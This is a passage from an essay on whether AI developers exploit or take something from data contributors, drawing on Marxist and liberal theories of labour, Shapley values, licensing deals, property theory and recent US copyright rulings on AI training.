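Benn and Lazar reject the charge that companies exploit individual users, but find it much more persuasive when applied to users as a group. One person's data is worth little, but everyone's data combined has made technology companies enormously rich. Benn and Lazar are even more concerned about the power companies have because they control the "means of prediction", a phrase adapted from the legal scholar Julie Cohen. This control lets companies decide what anyone can learn from the data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, executives at Apple and Google, rather than elected governments, decided how to weigh privacy against public health.

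This is close to how most people understand the word. Ferguson, in *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation*, reports a study in which people across the political spectrum saw exploitation as the unjust use of power to secure unequal outcomes. Philosophers have reached similar conclusions. Venkatesh (2021), in *Surveillance capitalism*, thinks the relation between data companies and users closely resembles the one Marx described between capitalists and workers. Miller, in *New Research Challenges Tech Giants to Recognize Users as Laborers, Not Byproducts*, describes a 2026 paper in which Tae Wan Kim and Nicholas Vincent argue that companies extract value from users while giving them no bargaining power.

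Benn and Lazar wrote about advertising and recommendations before ChatGPT appeared, but their argument fits AI training well. A language model could not exist without many people's combined text, even though any one person's text makes almost no difference to it. The argument also covers people who never dealt with the developer.

A company could exploit a group without exploiting any particular member of it. Suppose a thousand people push a lorry out of the mud when nine hundred could have done it. The driver could tell any one of them that he would have managed without her, but he could not use that as a reason to thank nobody.

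Roemer's withdrawal test makes the claim about groups more precise. If all the chatbot's users left together, taking their conversations and their per-head share of society's machines and money, they could set up their own chatbot. If they used the data as profitably as the developer did, each user would get the full surplus of $25 a month instead of $17, and the developer would lose its $8 per user. Since the users would be better off and the developer worse off, the developer is exploiting them by Roemer's test. However, the users would have to pay for engineers and research out of the extra $8, and the result would change if that cost more than $8 per user.

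The result also depends heavily on the machines. Suppose that, as in Roemer's feudal test, the users left with only what they already have, which is their data. Each user would lose a chatbot that had given him a gain of $17, and the developer would lose its $8. Both sides would be worse off, so there would be no exploitation of this kind. (Data is non-rival, so in both versions we have to assume that the developer cannot keep a copy.)

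Under Roemer's test, therefore, any exploitation comes more from the unequal ownership of computers and capital than from the use of people's data. Even if the developer had trained its model entirely on text it had bought at a fair price, users might still be better off leaving with a share of the machines. Someone who thinks training on data without consent is a distinct wrong would need a different argument.

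Another structural argument concerns competition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Gabriel Wollner holds that a structure exploits people when someone has to take unfair advantage of others to maximise revenue. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* describes AI development in much this way. A profit-driven company needs as much data as it can get at the lowest possible cost, and one that paid every contributor would have higher costs than its rivals.

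This helps to explain why so many companies behave alike, but it could also become an excuse, and a weaker one for AI developers than for Zwolinski's sweatshop owners. Competition may pressure AI developers, but they choose their own default settings and write their own terms, and some have shown that a chatbot can stay viable with an opt-out.

The language community has the strongest case as a group. Losing one forum writer's data would hardly affect a model trained on the writing of millions of others, but a developer that wants a speech model for a small language has only a few thousand possible sources. Together, the speakers own nearly all the data the developer could use, and little of it is redundant. If the developer had approached them before using the recordings, they could have bargained for a good price or some control over the model, and the price of their data in Wertheimer's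 competitive market would no longer be almost nothing.

Vrousalis's concern about domination may also apply to the speakers later. If the company's model became the only practical way to use the language on a phone, the speakers would depend on the company, which could raise its prices or drop the service. On his view, the company would exploit them only once it used that dependence to enrich itself, and that would be exploitation even if they were still better off than they had been without a model.

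## Is producing data a kind of work, and what is it worth?

Marx's charge of exploitation is about workers, so it applies to contributors only if producing data is a kind of work. The illustrator certainly worked on her portfolio, although nobody hired her to train a model. It is harder to say whether someone works for a company by posting on its site, scrolling through it or chatting with its assistant. Scholars who regard these activities as unpaid work that creates value for the company call them digital labour.

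### From television audiences to social media users

The argument began with television. In *Communications* (1977), the Canadian political economist Dallas Smythe argued that commercial broadcasters, whose programmes are free to watch, sell their viewers to advertisers. Advertisers buy the attention of a certain number of people of known age, income and habits, and ratings firms such as A.C. Nielsen check that the broadcaster has delivered them. Smythe compared the programmes to the "free lunch" that saloons once put out to attract drinkers.

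Smythe also thought the audience works. In his view, people complete the advertiser's marketing by learning from advertisements which brands to buy, and in the same hours they recover for the next day's paid job. He concluded that for most people all waking time is work time, which goes too far. An audience can be sold to advertisers without working for anyone, just as cattle can be sold without being the farmer's employees. And if every waking hour is work, calling something work no longer helps us decide who is owed a wage.

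The internet supplied better examples, because its users visibly make things. In 1999, seven of the fifteen thousand volunteers who helped run America Online, an internet provider, asked the US Department of Labor whether the company owed them back pay for hosting its chat rooms. In *Free Labor*, Terranova (2003) used the volunteers' work as an example of labor that people give willingly and without pay, "enjoyed and exploited" at the same time. Her explanation, which also fits the forum writer well, was that people wanted to make things and talk to each other, and businesses had found ways to make money from that. She did not think that companies had tricked the volunteers or taken from a culture that grew up outside the market.

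In *With or Without Marx?* (2012), the Austrian media theorist Christian Fuchs extended the idea to everything people do on social media. Facebook records what its users do and offers the data to advertisers, so Fuchs counted all their time on the site as labour. Facebook reported 10.5 billion minutes of use a day in January 2011, which comes to about 64 billion hours a year, or 35 million full-time jobs. Because Facebook pays its users nothing, Fuchs called their rate of exploitation, Marx's ratio of unpaid to paid labour, infinite.

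His critics Adam Arvidsson and Eleanor Colleoni pointed out that Facebook's profit for 2010 came to only about $0.70 per user. Fuchs replied that they had confused value, which Marx measured in hours, with price, which we measure in money. That is a fair answer on Marx's terms, but an infinite rate of exploitation is not very informative. The rate is the same for someone who looks at Facebook for one minute a year as for a slave who works all his life, because neither gets a wage.

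Hours also seem a poor measure of what users contribute. Facebook made $1 billion in 2011, which is about 1.6 cents for each hour Fuchs counts. Arvidsson and Colleoni (2011) argue in *Value in Informational Capitalism and on the Internet* that the value people create online has little to do with the time they spend. This is even clearer in AI training, where an expert's five-minute answer may be more useful than an evening of scrolling.

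In *Surveillance and Alienation in the Online Economy* (2011), Mark Andrejevic offered a more careful version, defining exploitation as extracting labour that is unpaid, coerced and alienated. Labour is alienated when workers lose control of what they do and make, and it becomes someone else's power over them. He distinguished what users deliberately post from the records companies keep of their behaviour, such as what they click on and buy. Users have some control over their posts but almost none over the records, which companies use to influence them, so he thought the case for exploitation was stronger for the records.

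Generative AI makes that distinction less important, because developers now want the posts themselves. The illustrator's case also fits the idea of alienation better than targeted advertising does, because developers use her own pictures to build a product that competes with her.

### Services built to collect training data

Fuchs and Andrejevic were writing mainly about advertising. In *The Ethics of AI*, Mühlhoff (2025) applies the argument to AI training. He argues that today's AI depends more on capturing human intelligence than on imitating it, and that companies design their services so that people's everyday activity supplies the data. He calls this activity a new form of labour.

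One of his examples is the ESP Game, which appeared around 2004. Two strangers saw the same picture and scored points when they typed the same word for it. Each match also gave the picture a reliable label. Another example is face tagging, in which a social network suggests names for people in a photograph and the user picks the right one. Tests that ask website visitors to prove they are human by picking out traffic lights can collect labels in the same way.

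These examples strengthen the case for calling the activity work, because a company designed the task to get what it produces. A chatbot user who marks an answer as bad does much the same thing as someone the developer pays to rate answers. But most training text comes from places that, like the plumbing forum, nobody designed to train a model. The forum writer did something very like work, but she did it for people with leaking taps, and the developer used her posts only later.

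### Objections to calling it work

Many people who post or chat online would say they are relaxing. Nancy Baym and Robert Burnett studied fans who promote Swedish independent music without pay, and thought that calling these fans exploited would ignore how much pleasure and friendship they get from it. Andrejevic replied that workers can enjoy their craft and still be exploited. He is right, but his reply shows only that enjoyable activities can be work, so we still need a way to tell which of them are.

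Economists who study housework use a test that Margaret Reid proposed in 1934, which counts an activity as productive work if we could pay somebody else to do it for us. Cooking dinner passes, but watching a film does not. By this test the illustrator is working, and so is the forum writer, since a paid plumber could have answered the same questions. The chatbot user is not working, because he cannot hire someone to talk through his failing marriage in his place. The bystander, who was writing to a friend, was not working either. The language community is a mixed case, because grandparents who tell stories to their grandchildren are not working, but linguists do pay speakers to make recordings.

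The test also supports Bolaño's objection, in *Digitalisation and Labour*, to Fuchs's view that merely surfing a commercial website is labour. Fuchs would answer that people once refused to recognise housework as work, for equally bad reasons. The comparison supports counting the forum writer's answers as work, because they meet other people's needs as housework does, but it gives much less support for counting scrolling through holiday photographs.

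Kim and Vincent's *Are We Horses?* takes a position in between. It asks whether people online are more like workers or like horses, whose manure somebody else finds useful. It concludes that scrolling, clicking and solving puzzles can be a "thin form of labor", and that the main issue is whether the platform's terms are fair. This is sensible, but it makes the label "labor" less important, since terms can be unfair to people who are not workers.

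Another objection is that nobody tells users what to do. An employer can set an employee's hours and dismiss her if she ignores them, while a Facebook user can post whenever he likes. Andrejevic, following the philosopher Nancy Holmstrom, replies that Marx thought people were coerced if they owned nothing but their ability to work, even without a boss giving orders. Fuchs thinks fear of losing friends and reputation puts similar pressure on social media users, though he accepts that those who leave do not die and are only likely to be more isolated.

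That is a large concession. Andrejevic also doubts that ordinary posts are surplus labour, meaning work beyond what people would do to meet their own needs and desires. He admits that coercion is harder to show without surplus labour. He adds that things would be different if people needed social networks to earn a living and employers required them to use one. The same would be true of employees who have to use a chatbot that trains on their conversations.

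Some Marxists object that users create no value for platforms. In *From Whom Does Facebook Extract Exchange Value?* (2012), Jakob Rigi argues that Facebook's income is rent, which advertisers pay out of the surplus their own employees produced, much as a shopkeeper pays a landlord out of his takings. He concludes that if users formed a cooperative and sold their own data, they would take Facebook's place in living off other people's wage labour.

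Rigi's position depends partly on the view that digital information has no value in Marx's sense, which *Digital Information and Value* disputes. Comor (2015) thinks that Fuchs and his critics Arvidsson and Colleoni all misread Marx. The dispute seems hard to settle without the labour theory of value, which few economists now accept, but the forum writer does not need to settle it. The fee her platform gets for licensing its archive looks like rent, since the platform charges for access to something it controls. Even if it is rent, we can still ask why the platform should collect all of it on answers she wrote.

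### Data as labour in a market economy

Some economists also want to treat data as labour, but for reasons Marx would have rejected. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) argues that technology companies treat data as capital, as if they had created it by watching people. Users therefore are not paid and have little incentive to supply better data, and the gains from AI go to too few people.

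Two of the paper's five authors, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, were leading advocates of the idea. In *Should we treat data as labor?*, a commentary on the paper, they blame a missing market. A few large platforms are close to being the only buyers of data, which economists call monopsony. A monopsonist buys less in order to keep prices low. This is unfair to the sellers and wasteful, because people who would have supplied good data at a reasonable price never do. Lanier and Weyl hope that paid data work could provide income and a sense of purpose to people whose jobs AI replaces.

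These writers object that users receive no wage, whereas Marx thought a wage hides exploitation. If Facebook began paying its users for one hour in every ten, Fuchs's rate of exploitation would fall from infinity to 900%, but he would still call it exploitation. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues would ask whether the price was close to what a well-functioning market would pay. Nowak (2022), in *Data Labour as Alienated or Liberated Labour?*, criticises their proposal from the left, describing its aim as the economic inclusion of everyday users.

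The liberal argument also has its own difficulty. Even a competitive market would pay almost nothing for one person's data, so breaking up the large platforms would not solve the problem. Lanier and Weyl seem to recognise this, since they say competition may not be enough and propose "data labor unions" that could bargain for many people at once and call strikes.

### Marginal value and the Shapley value

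A developer could therefore accept that contributors are doing work and still say that it owes them nothing, because no single contribution matters. The marginal value of someone's data is how much less the model would be worth if only their data were removed. This is close to zero for nearly every contributor, so the marginal values can add up to almost nothing even when the model is worth billions.

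In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed another way to divide a joint product. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time, in random order. Each of them gets credit for whatever the model's worth rises by when she joins. Her Shapley value is her average credit over every possible order. For contributor *i*, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

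Here *n* is the number of contributors, *S* is a group of contributors that does not include *i*, and |S| is its size. v(S) is the worth of a model trained on the group's data. The second bracket is what *i* adds to the group, and the first is the probability that exactly those people joined before her. We multiply the two brackets for every possible group, including the empty one, and add up the results.

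Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each have some data. Any two people's data is enough to train a model worth 90, and adding the third person's doesn't increase its value. One person's data alone is useless. Ana's marginal value is 90 − 90 = 0, because the model would be worth just as much with only Ben's and Cara's data. The same is true of Ben and Cara.

To find Ana's Shapley value, we go through the groups that she might join:

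| Who is there before Ana | Probability | What Ana adds | Probability × addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben only | 1/6 | 90 | 15 |
| Cara only | 1/6 | 90 | 15 |
| Ben and Cara | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Her Shapley value is 30. By symmetry Ben and Cara get 30 each as well, so the three shares account for the whole 90.

The developer needs the contributors as a group but could do without any one of them, just as the lorry driver could have managed without any one of the people pushing. The negligible marginal value of one person's data therefore does not show that the person is owed nothing.

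The example doesn't show that Ana is owed 30, however, because it leaves out the developer, whose engineers and computers are also necessary. If we add the developer as a fourth party without whom there is no model, its Shapley value is 45 and the others get 15 each.

The developer's share grows as the data becomes more redundant. Suppose a thousand speakers of a small language have recordings, and a speech model works only once it has enough of them. If the developer needs recordings from any 900 speakers, the speakers' Shapley values add up to about 90% of what the model is worth. If any 100 would do, the total is about 10%. Redundancy is therefore a reason to pay contributors less, but it does not reduce their share to zero. These figures assume that only one company could build the model. If several could, each company's share would be smaller.

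The Shapley value also has a more basic limit. It can be used to divide a sum among people who have a claim to it, but not to decide who has a claim. Charles Dickens probably has a positive Shapley value in any model that writes English, but few people think that developers owe his descendants money. By the same reasoning, the plumber who learned from the forum writer would have to credit her with part of his income. Contributors therefore need another reason why the developer should share its gains, such as the complaint about free riding. If they have one, they can use the Shapley value to rebut the developer's reply that each of them made no difference.

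Each person's share would still usually be small, but small amounts matter when there are enough of them. A company that underpays a hundred million people by $5 each keeps $500 million that should have gone to them.

### Tracing a model's performance to its data

Nobody can calculate exact Shapley values for a large model, because that would mean training a separate model for every possible group of contributors. Three contributors make 8 groups, and thirty make more than a billion. *Data Shapley* (2019), by Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou, estimated the values for much smaller models by sampling random orders of the training data. Data with low values often turned out to be mislabelled or corrupted, which suggests the method was measuring something real.

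Jiachen Wang and colleagues, in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), introduced a method that needs less computation because it estimates what each piece of text contributes while the model trains. In tests on small language models, they found that a passage could contribute noticeably to an output even when the two shared little wording. This matters to contributors because a search for copied passages would miss such influence.

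In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used another technique, influence functions, to estimate how a model's output would change if a given passage counted slightly more in training. They studied models with up to 52 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and found that influence was typically spread over many passages. Because an influence function estimates a marginal effect, payments based on it could repeat the developer's mistake of giving little or nothing to people whose data overlaps with other people's.

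All of these methods need access to the training data and usually to the model, so contributors would have to rely on the developer to run them or let someone else run them. Someone also has to decide what counts as performance. A thousand plumbing answers may make a model much better at plumbing and no better at writing code, and neither result measures how much money the developer earned from the answers.

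It is much easier to estimate the value of a few large collections than of millions of people's posts. For example, a developer could compare models trained with and without an entire forum. But the natural step would then be to pay the forum's owner, which is roughly what happens in the market already.

### Who gets paid for data

When Reddit filed to list its shares in February 2024, it disclosed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years. It expected at least $66.4 million of that in 2024. In its annual reports, Reddit includes data licensing in "other revenue", which came to about $115 million for 2024, compared with nearly $1.2 billion from advertising.

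Reddit also said that its users had written more than a billion posts and 16 billion comments. Divided equally among them, the $203 million comes to about 1.2 cents each. Someone like the forum writer, with two thousand answers, would account for about $24, though useful plumbing advice is presumably worth more to a developer than the average comment. The money went to Reddit. The company invited some moderators and active users to buy shares at the price it offered other investors, but this was not payment for what they had written.

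Reddit could fairly say that it had paid for years to run the site and that the archive would not exist without it. By Shapley's reasoning, that entitles it to a share, perhaps a large one, but not to the whole amount, since the archive would not exist without the users either.

Book authors have sometimes done better. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins asked some of its authors whether an AI company could train on their books for three years, and offered them $2,500 a title. Academic authors had less say. Informa, which owns the publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal that year giving Microsoft access to its content for an initial fee of $10 million, and some of the academics who had written that content complained that nobody had asked them. (Anthropic's later settlement with authors came to about $3,000 a book, but it was paying to end a lawsuit.)

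The difference between the HarperCollins authors and the academics seems to lie mostly in whether the publisher thought it needed their permission. A book is longer than a forum post and usually takes far more work, but the academics had also written books and articles. Prices for data depend on who can withhold it, and a contributor who has already signed away that power may get nothing, however useful her work is.

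This is also a problem in the newer market for office files and emails, which a WIRED article quoted by EPIC calls a "gold rush". Even if removing names solved the privacy problem, it wouldn't settle who gets the money. Employees write the files, but in most cases their employer owns them and can sell them. The employer can say it already paid for this work through salaries. That is a better answer than Reddit can give its users, who never had a salary. But most employees agreed to their pay before anyone thought of selling their emails to train AI, and the model that learns from those emails may eventually do part of their jobs.

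## Has anything been taken from people whose work is used in training?

An employer that sells its staff's emails can usually say it owns those emails. The illustrator's complaint is simpler because she owns the pictures in her portfolio. She says the developer, which paid her nothing, took something that belonged to her. Whether it did depends on how people come to own what they make and what that ownership entitles them to forbid.

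### Locke's theory of property

Locke held that each person owns himself and therefore owns his labour. When he works on something that nobody owns, he mixes his labour with it and makes it his property. Someone who gathers acorns in a common wood, for example, owns the acorns. But Locke added that the person must leave "enough, and as good" for others, a condition philosophers call the proviso. Someone who fences off the only well in a desert violates it.

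The American philosopher Robert Nozick took much from Locke but doubted that mixing your labour with a thing is enough to make it yours. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he asked whether you would come to own the sea by pouring a can of your tomato juice into it. You seem to have just lost the juice. A follower of Locke can answer that labour usually improves a thing, whereas the juice doesn't improve the sea. Nozick then asked why the worker should own the whole thing instead of just the value he added.

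These doubts matter less for drawings than for land. A farmer improves a field that was already there, but nearly everything valuable about the illustrator's dragon comes from her. She drew on what Goetze calls "creative building-blocks", such as stories, ideas and artistic techniques, which other people can still use. Locke's theory therefore gives her a good claim to own the drawing.

It is less clear what an artist can forbid, since data is non-rival and she still has her drawing after a developer copies it. But an owner can have a complaint without losing anything, as when a stranger spends a week in her empty holiday cottage and leaves it spotless. She cannot, however, stop a passing architect from studying the roof and building one like it. Anyone who calls training theft has to show that it is more like staying in the cottage than studying the roof.

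### Goetze's argument that AI art is theft

Goetze starts from artists' protests against image generators and asks what kind of theft the protesters mean. One open letter called AI training "the greatest art heist in history". A heist removes a work from its owner, and Goetze accepts that training does not do this to a digital image.

A plagiarist takes credit for a work, but its author still has the work itself. Goetze considers three kinds of plagiarism and thinks that none of them is the central complaint about training. The first is copying a picture from the training data, which image generators do sometimes but not often. The second is a student handing in a generated picture as her own, which is wrong because it deceives her teacher and would be fine if the assignment allowed it. The third, imitating an artist's style, comes closer to the central complaint. Users of the image generator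 Stable Diffusion found that they got better fantasy scenes by adding the name of the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski to their prompts, and Rutkowski reports less interest in his commissioned work. But novices also imitate the artists they admire, so a developer could blame immature users and say that the training wasn't wrong.

The remaining possibility is that training steals artists' labour. Goetze quotes an artist who compared drawings to wheat. Bakers normally buy their wheat, the artist wrote, but AI developers have built robots that harvest the farmer's field without asking. Goetze supports the comparison with Locke's theory of property. On this view, artists own their creative labour, so they own what they make with it. A developer that trains on their pictures without permission is like a thief who bakes a cake with stolen grain, and whose work in baking it does not give him a right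 to the cake.

Marx's charge was different, because the worker he describes sells her labour to a capitalist who owns the means of production. Artists own their pens and software, and they sell nothing to the developer, which takes the finished product. The charge of labour theft therefore avoids the problem that exploitation seems to require an exchange. If the argument works, Goetze says, it applies beyond image generators to ChatGPT and any other model whose developer used people's creative work without their permission.

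The comparison with grain is misleading, partly because the farmer no longer has her grain, while the illustrator still has her picture. Also, much of what a model learns from a drawing, such as how shadows fall or how a few lines can suggest fur, consists of artistic processes and principles, which Goetze says nobody can own. To that extent, the developer used the picture to learn things the illustrator never owned.

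Goetze could reply that the developer had to copy the picture to learn from it. That is true, but then the wrong is in the copying rather than the learning. He could also say that the illustrator owns her particular way of combining these elements. That would mean she owns a style and could forbid humans from imitating it too.

### Three differences between a developer and an art student

Artists constantly learn from one another's pictures. To avoid the conclusion that nearly all art is theft, Goetze points to three differences between AI training and human learning.

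The first concerns norms of sharing. Artists who post their work generally expect other people to learn from it, and many are glad when they do. No such norm covered collecting pictures to train a model, so Goetze thinks developers needed explicit consent. He draws on Kai Spiekermann and colleagues, who argue that people normally may not take information from others without permission. Secretly copying someone's notes, for example, would be wrong. On this view, using what belongs to someone without her consent can be theft even if she is not deprived of anything.

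But the notes are private. For published work, the presumption seems to be that people may use it in new ways unless a norm forbids it. The first search engines copied web pages for a purpose that no existing norm covered, and most website owners did not think of this as theft. Breaking a norm about how to use something is also different from stealing it. A visitor who photographs a painting in a gallery that bans cameras breaks a rule but does not steal the painting. Goetze is probably right that many artists would have refused if developers had asked. That supports a complaint about consent if the artists had a claim against this use of their work, which their consent would have waived.

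The second difference is that image generators distribute income unfairly. Goetze admits Locke's proviso does not apply directly, because a developer that trains on a picture leaves it available to everyone else. He keeps the idea of a fair share and turns to the American philosopher John Rawls, who thought that inequalities in wealth and opportunity should benefit the worst off. Image generators draw on billions of pictures and work quickly, so they can take income from artists who already earn little and pass it to large technology companies. Goetze adds that companies that repeatedly ignore artists' wishes damage the artists' self-respect.

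This may well be unjust, but it is hard to see why it is theft, since a generator trained only with artists' consent could do the same damage. Goetze himself says that the unjust distribution would persist even if developers paid artists royalties. If an injustice remains after the owner has been paid, it must be something other than the taking of her property.

The third difference is a historical pattern that Goetze takes from Zuboff and calls colonial. A powerful group seizes a resource, declares a right to it and keeps the profits, while the people it took the resource from lose their livelihoods. The comparison may help explain why artists are so angry, but it cannot establish that anything was stolen. Indigenous peoples had a claim to their land whatever the conquerors declared, but the two sides dispute whether the illustrator has a similar claim against a developer that learns from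 her pictures.

### What copyright is for

Some people who sympathise with artists reject the charge of theft. Shoemaker, whose 2024 paper Bozenhard cites, asked what copyright is for and whether its purpose supports a right against training. In Britain and the United States, the usual answer is that copyright encourages people to make works that the public will value. An artist gets copyright automatically for almost anything original, but it protects her mainly against copying. A patent gives much wider control over how others use an invention, but an inventor has to apply for one and show that the invention is new, useful and not obvious.

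A right to forbid any use of a picture would give artists something like a patent without requiring them to meet the conditions for one. Human artists also use existing pictures when they make new ones, so they would need licences too. Shoemaker expected most struggling artists to pay more for these licences than they received from licensing their own work.

A second tradition, associated with France and with Immanuel Kant, treats a work as its author's speech. On this view, anyone who publishes a book without permission makes its author speak against his will. But a developer that trains a model on the illustrator's drawings does not show them to an audience. Shoemaker compared the model to a notebook in which a visitor to the Louvre records the typical heights, materials and curves of the sculptures. A sculptor could learn a great deal from the notebook, although it contains no copy of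 any sculpture.

The notebook comparison does not fit the few famous books that a chatbot could reproduce almost whole. If someone could rebuild a statue exactly from the notebook, it would be odd to insist that the notebook contained nothing of the statue. But this objection is little help to an illustrator whose portfolio the model can't reproduce.

Shoemaker also considered a narrower right that would apply only to AI training. He thought it would be arbitrary because its only purpose would be to protect artists from a new competitor, and copyright was not meant to protect workers from new machines. He took the loss of income seriously but thought more public funding for the arts would be a better answer.

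*The AI Copyright Trap* (2025) describes generative AI as a real threat to creators but warns them against relying on copyright. One mistake it identifies is assuming that copying without permission is always wrong. Another is the "if value, then (property) right" fallacy, assuming that someone must own a thing because it is valuable. Pointing out this fallacy is a good reply to anyone who argues that developers must owe contributors money because the data was worth so much.

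### The "freedom to learn"

Technology investors make a related argument that appeals to liberty. Perault (2026), in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, argues that people with lawful access to information should be free to read, analyse and build on it, with or without a machine. He would still forbid developers to get round a paywall or produce outputs that infringe copyright. He was writing for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, and he argues that requiring permission would hurt startups most because they cannot afford the deals that large companies make. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, also defends training as lawful in *AI and Copyrights* (2026).

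These groups would benefit financially from winning the argument, but that does not make them wrong, and some of their allies have no such stake. EFF, the digital rights group that defends scraping as automated browsing, worries that copyright owners could use control over training data to shut out new competitors. The blog Copyhype replies that AI companies also pay engineers, chip makers and power companies, and nobody calls those payments a threat to competition. This answers the complaint about cost well, but it does not show that authors have a right to payment. A company needs a contract to use an engineer's labour or a supplier's electricity, but whether it needs one to learn from a published book is the point in dispute.

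The phrase "freedom to learn" also covers two different freedoms. People need the freedom to read in order to think for themselves. A company that trains a model and sells access to it is making a product, and its freedom to do so matters much less.

### Restricting AI without restricting people

In 2026, McIntyre tried to explain why a right against AI training need not restrict human learning. Bozenhard sets out two of McIntyre's arguments. In the first, McIntyre supposes that creators have wide rights over their work, similar to a patent holder's. When a student learns from a picture, her freedom of thought would normally outweigh those rights. An AI model has no moral status and therefore no freedom of thought, so the creator's rights would still apply to training.

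This would answer the objection that a right against AI alone is arbitrary. But McIntyre came to doubt that creators have such wide rights. Perault would add that people use AI to learn, so restricting training also restricts them. That is a fair point, but freedom of thought has never required anyone to supply the tools for free. A bookshop can charge a student for Kant's books without limiting her freedom to think about him.

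McIntyre's second argument compares websites to art galleries. A gallery can let visitors look at the paintings but forbid cameras. Similarly, a website's owner can admit human readers but keep out software that collects data for AI. The argument relies only on the owner's existing control over the site, not on a new kind of property in pictures. It also gives moral weight to robots.txt, which developers can otherwise treat as a request.

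The right belongs to the website's owner, however, and Bozenhard doubts that most artists have enough influence to bargain for its protection. A platform can also change its rules or train its own model. The forum writer would be no better off, since a platform with the right to keep scrapers out could also charge a developer for access to her posts.

Bozenhard thinks human artists differ from AI models in what he calls inspirational responsibility, meaning that artists have to answer for how they use other people's work. Readers can praise James Joyce for what he made of Homer's *Odyssey*, and they can blame a plagiarist. A model cannot deserve praise or blame because it is not a person. He thinks creative communities depend on this responsibility for trust, originality and proper credit, and he sees that as a reason to restrict training.

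This reason is probably not enough. A photocopier can't be held responsible for anything either, but we still let people use one and hold them responsible for what they copy. A developer likewise chose its training data and can explain the choice. Bozenhard worries that so many people would share the responsibility that there would be too much of it to assign, but a company with thousands of employees can still be answerable for what it does. He also leaves open what property right would follow from his idea.

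### Unjust enrichment

Contributors may have a claim even if they do not own their data. In *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment*, Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan draw on the law of unjust enrichment, which covers gains that a person has no right to keep. If a stranger pays money into your account by mistake, you have to return it even though you did nothing wrong. To win, a claimant has to show that the other person gained, that the gain came at the claimant's expense, and that keeping it without paying would be unjust.

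Unjust enrichment falls between wrongful gains, such as a thief's, and rightful ones, which the person paid for or received as a gift. A court can make a thief give up all his profits. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan imagine a case of unjust enrichment in which Bob faints in the street and Alice, a doctor, treats him. Bob has done nothing wrong and agreed to nothing, but he owes Alice her normal fee. A homeowner who installs security cameras, by contrast, cannot charge the neighbours for making their houses safer too. She knew they would benefit and went ahead without asking for payment, so the law treats her as having waived it.

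They argue that AI training is more like Alice's case. Most creators finished their work before anyone imagined it could train a model, and they probably would not have volunteered to help build their own replacement. A court could therefore order developers to pay a fair price without giving creators a veto over training. Alice earns her fee even if Bob dies, because he owes her for the treatment rather than the result. Similarly, creators would not have to prove how much their work had improved the model.

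This fits the illustrator well because, like Alice, she does her work for a living, and nobody would assume she meant to do it for free. The forum writer is more like a passer-by who gives Bob first aid, and a court would probably treat that passer-by as a volunteer. The forum writer could reply, as she did to the platform, that she meant her gift only for people with leaking taps.

The requirement that the gain come at the contributor's expense is a bigger obstacle. Alice gave Bob time she could have spent on another patient, but the illustrator did no extra work for the developer. The illustrator can point to lost commissions, whereas the forum writer has lost no income and would have written the same answers anyway. The comparison with an emergency is also imperfect, because Alice could not ask an unconscious man to agree to a price, but a developer could have asked a large publisher.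 Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan reply that bargaining with so many creators is impossible, which is a better excuse in the forum writer's case than in the publisher's.

They also have to explain why the plumber who learns from the forum writer's answers owes her nothing. They answer that people who publish something naturally waive payment for what human readers learn from it. That is plausible, but it makes the unjust enrichment claim depend on what contributors can reasonably be taken to have agreed to. The claim therefore still raises the question of consent, although it avoids the question of who owns the data.

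### How courts have ruled

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

In June 2025 two federal judges in California applied this test to language models trained on books, and both ruled for the developers on the question of training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup compared the authors' complaint to complaining that teaching children to write well would lead to more competing books. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria called that comparison a poor one, because a class of children cannot flood the market as a single model can. He still ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors had not produced enough evidence of market harm. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training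 Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026), both decisions depended on the facts before each judge, so neither settled the question for later cases.

Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains that Alsup accepted the training but not the library that Anthropic had built from pirated copies of books. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, the largest known settlement of an American copyright case. A new judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved the settlement in July 2026 and rejected arguments that it was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that it covers more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them.

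Alsup's ruling does not support the common claim that this settlement proves AI companies have to pay for training data. He objected to the pirated copies, but he allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. An author whose book the company had bought second-hand would have received nothing, even if the model learned the same things from it.

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, did better against the startup Ross Intelligence. Ross wanted to train a legal search tool on Westlaw's headnotes, its editors' short summaries of legal points. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*, Thomson Reuters argued that it had refused Ross a licence, and that Ross then obtained the material through another company and marketed its tool as a cheaper replacement for Westlaw. The ABA Journal reported that in February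 2025 the trial judge found Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and rejected its fair use defence.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled against Ross on 29 September 2026. Mills (2026) probably reads the decision too broadly in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, taking it to mean that training is not fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed this was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expect others to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases soon.

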